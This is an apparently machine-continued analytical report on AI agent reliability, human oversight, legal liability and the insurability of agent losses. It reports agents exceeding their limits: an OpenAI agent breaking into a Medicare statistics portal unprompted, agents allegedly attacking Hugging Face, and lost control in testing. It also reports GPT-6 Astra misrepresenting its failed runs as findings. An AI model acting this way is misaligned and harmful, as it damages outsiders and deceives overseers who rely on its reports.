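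Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step task fails about 10% of the time. Experimental prototypes ran for many more steps, which suggests that teams reduce autonomy when they deploy agents to real users. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether outputs were correct.

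In interviews, teams described how they restricted their agents. One let its agent read live systems and write bug reports but not change anything. Others made agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where automatic checks had to pass before any change went live. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had fixed the sequence of work in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it can choose how to work only within each stage. Just over half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees, who can spot and report mistakes before customers see them.

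Some teams also had experts review only some of the agent's answers. A second language model scored the answers, and experts checked the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would find out if the scoring model began to miss errors. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge paired it with human review.

These percentages come from small groups, recruited largely through the researchers' professional networks and events for people who build agents. Pan and colleagues present them as evidence of how teams work, and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also leaves out teams that gave up before a pilot, and it ended a year before the strongest models of late 2026. Its best evidence is the reasons the teams gave, which are close to what the threshold formula would predict. Teams have people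 approve each result when errors are serious and hard to detect, and give the agent more freedom when a test suite can check its work in seconds.

A later survey suggests that some firms had moved further, while others were having doubts. In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat asked 140 readers and panel members about changes to live software, or "production changes". *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes go live on automated checks alone and 24% were building towards it. Together these groups made up 56%, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

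Policy changes at most organisations could not plausibly explain a fall of 19 points in a month. VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected people each month, and the August group included more executives with the final say on purchases. That difference is unlikely to explain the fall, which also appeared among those executives alone, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled over the same month, from 31% to 59%, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. The survey is decent evidence that firms were divided about unreviewed changes in August 2026, but weak evidence of a trend.

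Plumb's article also reports that, among respondents whose organisations test agents or other language-model features before release, 61% said at least one had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This figure doesn't depend on comparing months, but we can't turn it into an error rate without knowing how many releases each organisation made. It does show why a manager might hesitate to let a passed test replace a person's approval.

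### Work that is mostly right

Much office work has no test suite, and an output can be largely correct and still unusable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

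Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standards for colleagues, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

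A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the grading criteria, so it can't be used as the success rate in the formula. By Epoch's standard the success rate was zero, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round the leading models did best on clearly specified work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement, such as planning an experiment or interpreting its results.

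One of the failures would have been hard for a reviewer to catch. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might have believed it. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to go back through the experiment, which takes far more work than reading the conclusions. In the formula, r is high for work like this, and a reviewer who does less will have a low c.

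Epoch had also dropped one task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt "most of the time", and Epoch now partly automates that step. This success rate is far below 99.9%, but a bad chart is obvious at a glance and requires only a second attempt.

### Will better models simply cross the threshold?

AI agents are already reliable enough to work unsupervised on tasks where mistakes cost the least. The objection to treating reliability as a lasting barrier is that agents will become reliable enough for tasks where a mistake costs $5,000, and then $500,000, without any special effort beyond making models more capable.

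The best-known evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. It has grown faster with more recent models, by about tenfold a year on one reading of METR's data.

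Employers need agents to succeed much more than half the time, and the length of task an agent can handle falls quickly as the required success rate rises. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). Later models handle much longer tasks, but they show the same kind of drop.

A simple model can estimate how long it might take to reach the required reliability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Then, once errors are rare, making the 50% horizon ten times longer cuts the error rate on any given task to about a tenth, which adds one nine to the agent's reliability. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, each nine takes a year, and at the older rate it takes about two. Going from 90% reliability, which is enough when an error costs $50, to the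 99.999% needed when an error costs $500,000 would take four more nines, or roughly four to eight years.

Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach them. They expect each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, to be about as hard as the last. The calculation above uses the same assumption and still reaches 99.999% within a decade, so progress could be fast even if each nine is equally hard. They acknowledge that they could be wrong. A straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, though they think a straight line is the wrong model.

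Four to eight years may be optimistic, for two reasons. First, if GPT-5 had been equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes, not 25, so its reliability fell faster than the simple model predicts. Second, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always take the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

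The measurements are also least certain where employers most need them. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. By November the strongest models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

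METR's assessments of individual models suggest what remains difficult. For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, METR (2026) tested the Anthropic model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in mid-2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In its summary on the later Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial advance over Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Progress is clearest where results are easy to check, which is also where supervising an agent costs firms the least.

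Even if an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised, a firm still has to verify that it is. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence in a success rate above 99.9% requires about 3,000 tasks in a row without an error. For a rate above 99.999%, it requires about 300,000. A firm that handles 1,000 such tasks a year would need 300 years to complete that many, and someone would have to check every result. METR's suite of about 230 tasks is too small to establish even a 99% success rate with that confidence.

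New models make it harder to establish that an agent is reliable, because test results for one model don't necessarily apply to its successor. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one broke their agents' workflows. If a firm changes models every six months, it may never collect enough evidence about any of them. Firms could pool their records, or test agents on difficult cases so that errors show up sooner. Developers with millions of users can also gather evidence much faster than any single customer. But even with better models, firms will still need long records of actual use to assess the risk of rare and expensive errors.

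Developers can also use AI to check AI. If an agent is right 99% of the time and an automated checker catches nine in ten of its errors, 99.9% of the results are correct after the check. A second checker that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise this to 99.99%. But two copies of the same model are likely to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so the real gain will often be smaller.

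On balance, the objection is right about a large and growing share of work. Better models directly weaken this barrier, and they should remove it earliest in jobs where mistakes cause small losses, steps can be reversed and work can be checked quickly. The barrier will last longest where a single mistake causes a very large loss and there are too few cases to build a track record.

### How much error people will accept

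The error rate that a firm, a profession or the public will accept is a social fact, and it need not be the rate that minimises costs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a crash cost $1 billion, a system that met the target would cause losses averaging $1 per flight hour. By the threshold formula, an airline should drop any check on such a system that costs more than $1 an hour. Most people would probably want to keep some of those checks.

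How reliable an agent must be to replace a person outright depends on that person's error rate and on how much each one's mistakes cost. Suppose a clerk costs $20 per case and makes a $5,000 error once in 100 cases, for an average total of $70 per case. An unsupervised agent that costs almost nothing to run could make the same error in up to 1.4% of cases and still be cheaper. But if customers, courts or newspapers react so strongly to an agent's mistake that it costs the firm $50,000, the agent must keep its error rate below 0.14%, about one-seventh of the clerk's.

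It isn't clear that people generally hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. Their tolerance for errors seems to depend more on whether a person can catch an error before it does harm than on whether a machine made it. The FDA set severe conditions for letting Sedasys, which controlled the drug itself, run without an anaesthesia professional on site. Yet hospitals adopted Epic's inaccurate sepsis alarm, and programmers adopted coding assistants that were often wrong, because in both cases the tool gave advice and a person made the decision. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful for assisting people but may be unacceptable when it acts alone.

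Companies have sound reasons to demand more reliability from an agent than from an employee. A clerk who misunderstands a rule gets some cases wrong until a colleague notices, whereas an agent may apply the same misunderstanding to every customer overnight. Managers also know from long experience that tired staff make more mistakes and that new staff need watching. An agent's failures can be harder to predict, since it may handle a hundred difficult cases and then fail an easy one.

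A stricter standard can also harm people. If an insurer's staff decide 2% of claims wrongly and an agent would decide 1% wrongly, with errors of the same kind, then keeping the agent out until its error rate falls to 0.1% means 100 extra wrong decisions for every 10,000 claims decided in the meantime. The insurer may still prefer to wait if it would have to answer for the agent's mistakes more often, or at greater cost, than for its staff's mistakes.

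## Who pays when an agent causes harm

In the reliability formula, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and a firm usually counts only the losses it will have to pay for. Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, adds other people's losses to L. Contracts can then shift some of the cost to another company. Two firms using the same agent with the same error rate can therefore make opposite decisions about letting it work alone if only one of them would have to pay for its mistakes.

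Suppose a furniture maker pays a developer $60,000 a year for an agent that orders timber. A supplier quotes a price per board, but the agent misreads it as a price per cubic metre and signs a two-year contract that will cost the furniture maker $4 million more than the timber is worth.

### Responsibility for the agent's acts

The supplier will demand payment, and the furniture maker will probably have to pay. A contract binds an employer when an employee signs it with authority the employer has given, or appears to have given. American law on electronic transactions leads to much the same result for software, even though software isn't a person and can't be an agent in the legal sense. Automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

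Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a similar mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the contracts were valid and the exchange had no right to cancel them. Courts can release a party from a mistaken contract if the other side knew of the mistake, but here the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, long before the trades. The furniture maker would have a better chance if a human at the supplier had noticed the error and kept quiet.

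A company is also responsible for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was not the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind any court, though lawyers cite it widely.

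*Mobley v. Workday* could make suppliers of hiring software liable for discrimination, alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had given it part of the work of choosing candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

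### Negligence

A person or firm is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care and harms them by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is nearly the same comparison as the reliability threshold, which weighs the cost of a check against the average loss from skipping it, but Hand's test also includes losses to outsiders. A firm that skips a $5 check when its agent's errors cost customers an average of $100 per task would have a poor defence.

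The furniture maker would also have to prove that the developer was careless and that more careful work would have prevented the misreading. Many legal scholars think such proof will usually be impossible with systems as opaque as language models, and conclude that companies selling AI should pay for the harm regardless of fault, a rule called strict liability. Mark Geistfeld describes this reasoning in the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, posted on LexBlog, and objects that it is biased towards strict liability.

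Herbosch (2025) is less worried about proof in *Liability for AI Agents*. Courts already handle medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient, and Herbosch argues that they can handle AI cases similarly, with targeted changes to existing law.

The unpredictability of agents is not much of a defense either. Courts generally require that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that after so many published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, deployers ought to know that it can happen. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else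 was at fault.

Even if the furniture maker could prove carelessness, its negligence claim would probably fail, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. When two companies have a contract with each other, American courts usually refuse negligence claims between them for purely financial loss and leave those losses to the contract.

### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

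The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. When deciding whether a product is defective, judges must also consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. A deployer that substantially modifies an agent can become liable as a manufacturer.

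The directive would not help the furniture maker. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone doesn't count, which rules out claims for many of the mistakes an office agent is likely to make.

The AI Liability Directive, a second European law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside the product directive therefore still depend mostly on the laws of 27 countries.

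### What the contract leaves with the deployer

The furniture maker's only remaining way to recover its losses is through its contract with the developer. Standard business terms from OpenAI and Anthropic have limited each side's total liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They have also excluded indirect losses, such as lost profits, and given no guarantee that the output will be correct. The developers do promise to defend customers against some copyright claims.

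With a cap of $60,000, the furniture maker could recover at most 1.5% of its $4 million loss, and only if it could show that the developer had broken the contract. The cap is far below the loss because the developer's price reflects the cost of running the model, while the loss depends on what the customer lets the agent sign. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a developer that accepted $4 million of risk for $60,000 a year would soon have to raise its prices.

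A liability cap in a contract binds only the companies that agreed to it. If an agent harms an outsider, that person can sue the deployer for the full loss, and the deployer can recover no more than the capped amount from the developer. Outsiders are often the ones harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the publicly reported incidents it analysed harmed people who had not directly used the system.

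### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent harmed an outsider without anyone telling it to. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

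OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency still had to confirm the flaw, fix it and search its systems, and the government set up a taskforce. Stone (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the company owed more to the people who had to deal with the result.

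It is unclear which law would make OpenAI pay. Services Australia had no contract with the company over the test, so no contractual cap applied, but it also had no contractual promise to enforce. Its loss was mostly staff time, and negligence law often doesn't compensate this kind of financial loss. OpenAI could also point to the flaw in the portal. Criminal law is a poor fit because hacking offences generally require intent. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden.

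In this case, the developer had also deployed the agent. If a retailer's agent had broken in while researching prices, Services Australia could have pursued both the retailer and the agent's developer, and each could have blamed the other. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents for dividing the blame, even though members of the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules.

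Governments can also sue without having lost money themselves. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents spent two and a half days breaking in. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The case may clarify what care a developer must take in testing, but it probably has little bearing on the furniture maker's timber contract.

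### Does uncertain liability deter deployment?

The argument that it does has four premises.

1. A mistake by the agent could cause a large loss.
2. The deployer would have to bear that loss.
3. The deployer knows this.
4. No contract or price can cover the loss.

If all four are true, a sensible firm will keep the agent out of the job or have a person approve what it does.

The size of the possible loss depends on the work. Air Canada lost C$812, and even a thousand such mistakes would cost a big airline very little. Firms can also limit the loss. If the furniture maker requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000, the agent can't sign a $4 million contract by itself. Liability may therefore more often lead firms to supervise agents than to reject them, which would fit the large share of companies that use agents but approve most of their actions.

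The contracts strongly suggest that deployers would bear most of the loss, but court cases so far show little sign of this. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, writes that companies that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

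A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that companies using other firms' AI tools carry most of the risk (Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026)). Gallagher Re earns money when companies insure such risks. Its conclusion seems to conflict with RAND's, but both could be right, since RAND counted past cases and Gallagher Re was judging who is exposed to future ones.

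RAND's figures may also miss losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Allianz finds confirmed AI losses relatively low, but thinks its industry has recorded many more as cyber or product liability claims. A company that loses money through its own agent may have nobody to sue and good reason to keep quiet. There could also be fewer lawsuits because firms that fear liability don't give agents the work that would lead to them. So although the RAND study is good evidence that deployers haven't faced many lawsuits, it is weak evidence that they face little risk.

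Some deployers know about the risk. When the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, it cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of European companies that planned to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle. The survey predates today's agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied worried most about reliability, although engineers may leave legal worries to someone else. Other firms don't know enough to be deterred. Blycha and colleagues believe staff in most organisations use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

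The claim that no contract or price can cover the loss is the weakest of the four. Digital Diagnostics accepted liability for its eye-screening software, so a developer can take on the risk when it controls a narrow product and knows how often it fails. A large company can also absorb losses itself. Suppose the purchasing agent saves $600,000 a year and has a 10% chance each year of causing a $4 million loss, for an average loss of $400,000 a year. A company with billions in revenue comes out $200,000 ahead per year on average and can survive a bad year. A firm that would go bankrupt from a $4 million loss might reasonably refuse to use the agent unless an insurer took the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policies to build an American insurance market that would speed up the use of AI instead of slowing it.

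If the chance of the loss could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, its average cost is between $200,000 and $1.2 million a year, and neither firm can tell whether the agent is worth using. Much of this uncertainty is about how often the agent fails, and only some is about the law. In the timber example, the law is fairly clear and leaves the furniture maker with nearly all of the loss. A statute confirming this would give the firm no new reason to use the agent.

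Legal uncertainty matters more when an agent can harm outsiders, because nobody knows how courts will divide those losses. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### When liability speeds adoption

Clear liability can also encourage adoption, because people use a technology more readily when they know that someone will compensate them if it fails. Since the 1970s, American law has capped a cardholder's losses from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Banks bore most of the remaining risk and invested heavily in detecting fraud. The cap doesn't fully explain why credit cards spread, but it removed a good reason to refuse one.

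How liability affects deployment depends on who has to pay. A rule that makes deployers compensate their customers may reassure customers but deter deployers. Moving the loss to developers should reassure deployers, but developers may then raise prices or stop selling agents for risky work. Something like this happened with medical implants around 1990, when American suppliers of implant materials faced large lawsuits over finished implants and some withdrew from the market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of new implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices.

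Herbosch identifies another problem, which arises when much of an agent's benefit goes to people who don't pay for its mistakes. Most of the gain from the eye test, for example, went to patients and insurers. If clinics also had to pay for every wrong result, they would have even less reason to use the test, however much good it did overall.

Liability therefore probably slows deployment most among organisations that have a lot to lose but can't easily negotiate better terms or absorb a large loss. Examples include a medium-sized hospital, an accountancy firm or a local authority, especially if its agent makes decisions about outsiders. Liability should have much less effect on a very large company, a firm whose agent only drafts documents for its own staff, or a business with too few assets to be worth suing.

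Better models weaken this barrier by making fewer mistakes, but they don't change who pays for the ones that remain. If firms respond by letting agents sign larger contracts, each remaining mistake will cost more. Negligence law could eventually push firms toward using agents. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. If agents become clearly safer than people at some task, a court could use the same reasoning to hold a firm liable for refusing to use one.

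## Whether losses caused by agents can be insured

If a $4 million mistake by an AI purchasing agent would bankrupt a furniture maker, the company can decline to use the agent, supervise it, or pay an insurer to take the risk. Whether an insurer will agree depends partly on the size of the loss and partly on how many of its other customers would suffer the same loss in the same year.

### How insurance pools losses

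Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake. Together they lose $10 million in an average year, or $10,000 per firm. If the mistakes are independent, the total is seldom far from the average. Twenty or more firms have a loss only about once in 300 years, so an insurer covering all of them would pay about $20 million in a very bad year.

Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and the only risk is a fault in it that would affect them all at once. Each firm still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and total losses still average $10 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the remaining year the insurer owes $1 billion. Insurers call these correlated losses because a shared cause affects many customers at once.

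Correlated losses make insurance expensive because the insurer needs enough money to pay claims in its worst years. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. Investors supply whatever money the premiums don't, and want an extra 10% a year for putting it at risk. If the losses are independent, the insurer needs $20 million and can charge each firm about $10,900 a year. If a shared fault would hit every firm at once, the insurer needs $1 billion and has to charge each firm $100,000, which is ten times the average loss. Few firms would pay that much for the coverage.

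Finding more customers doesn't solve this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a general formula for a shared fault that occurs with probability q. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where S is the average loss when the fault occurs and I is the average loss when it doesn't. In the example S is $1 million and I is zero, so the standard deviation stays at about $100,000 per firm even with a million customers. If the losses were independent, it would fall from about $3,100 per firm with 1,000 customers to about $100 with a million.

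Real agents fall between these extremes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. But their customers give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions. A fault that makes agents misread unit prices could ruin a furniture maker without affecting a hospital that uses the same model to draft letters. Even if only a tenth of each firm's risk came from a shared fault, though, the insurer would still have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion.

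### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses that happen by chance, at a predictable rate | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
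| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can afford | One fault could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | A moderate typical loss | Fines and damaged reputations can be costly, and there is little data |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Data is scarce now, but should be sufficient in a few years |
| Information asymmetry | Nearly as much knowledge of the risk as the customer has | They struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
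| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Acceptable limits | Maximum payouts high enough to be worth buying | They hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

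*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a summary of the same assessment, identifies maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. Allen lists the same three in one passage, but in another lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The association calls its ratings subjective, and they apply to generative AI as a whole, not to agents in particular.

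The verdict on average loss seems the weakest of the three. Allen supports it with losses ranging from the C$812 Air Canada owed a passenger to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. But that settlement was over books Anthropic used to develop its models, and an insurer covering refund agents doesn't need to know what a developer might owe authors. Losses from a single kind of work should vary much less.

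The problem of maximum possible loss is harder to solve. An insurer can limit what it pays on each policy, but 1,000 policies with a $1 million limit can still cost it $1 billion in one day. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the company supplying the model. This would make the remaining risks easier to insure but leave deployers without cover for a failure they can do little to prevent.

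### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Information asymmetry causes two problems. The first is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Suppose the furniture maker spends $50,000 a year to have a manager approve the agent's orders, which cuts the yearly chance of a $4 million loss from 10% to 1%. Without insurance, the approvals are worth the money because they prevent an average of $360,000 in losses a year. If an insurer would pay the whole loss, the firm could save $50,000 a year by dropping the approvals, leaving the insurer with a 10% risk at a premium based on a 1% risk.

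Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer. If the furniture maker bore 20% of any loss, the approvals would be worth $72,000 a year to it, and it would keep them. An insurer can also make approval a condition of the policy if it can find out whether the manager reads the orders.

Insurers also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers let agents draft orders and lose an average of $10,000 a year, while the other half let agents sign orders and lose an average of $50,000. If the insurer can't tell the two groups apart, it has to charge every customer about $30,000 a year. Most firms whose agents only draft orders will then leave, and the price for the remaining customers will rise toward $50,000.

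The Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries shows signs of this. Firms that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, were more interested in insurance. Allen cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that insurers collected little data on customers' AI use and couldn't always tell whether a customer used AI.

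The questions insurers already ask about computer security aren't enough to assess the risk from agents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes Erin Kenneally's study of 357 publicly reported AI incidents. Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, found that no standard security measure would have helped in 329 of them. For example, a password check can establish who gave an agent access to a payment system, but not whether the agent should have made a payment.

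### How insurers withdrew cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers covered AI-related losses because nothing in the wording ruled them out. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*. This began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional clauses, called exclusions, that remove losses related to generative AI from a policy.

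The broadest of these, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. A small amount of AI use may trigger the exclusion. A builder who used AI for only one estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the project, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

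The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed still broader wording that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If an injured customer wrongly accused a firm of using AI, the accusation could give the insurer grounds to refuse the firm's claim.

State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, according to a report in The Information that Allen cites. Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway were among the insurers that had filed for exclusions by then (Rosanes, 2026). The title of Rosanes's article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, overstates its evidence, which is a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, of 2,369 exclusion records in force by the end of July. These are records of filings with state regulators, not policies, and nobody has published a count of the businesses that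 have lost cover.

The general liability exclusions also removed less cover than it might seem for a firm that uses agents in an office. General liability insurance pays when a business injures people, damages their property or defames them. It would not have paid for the furniture maker's timber contract even without the exclusions. Professional liability insurance, which covers bad advice and faulty services, matters more to an accountancy firm with an agent, but Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading there too.

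Cyber insurance is a poor substitute because insurers designed it mainly for break-ins, and an agent that erases a customer database with permissions its owner gave it has not broken in. Allen notes that a policy may define a "user" as an employee or contractor, which could leave an agent's actions uncovered. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how insurers are trying to handle such cases. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for agents.

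The Geneva Association adapted a table from the broker Aon that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of insurance, and Allen counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This widely repeated count makes the gap in coverage look worse than it is, because a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk. For example, a customer's injury doesn't need to be covered by the firm's insurance for company directors if another policy covers it.

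### The size of specialist policies

Firms that lose cover under a standard policy can look for a specialist one. In 2026, limits on these policies reached $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for itself by October 2025. Both amounts are much smaller than Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which the company agreed to pay from its own funds.

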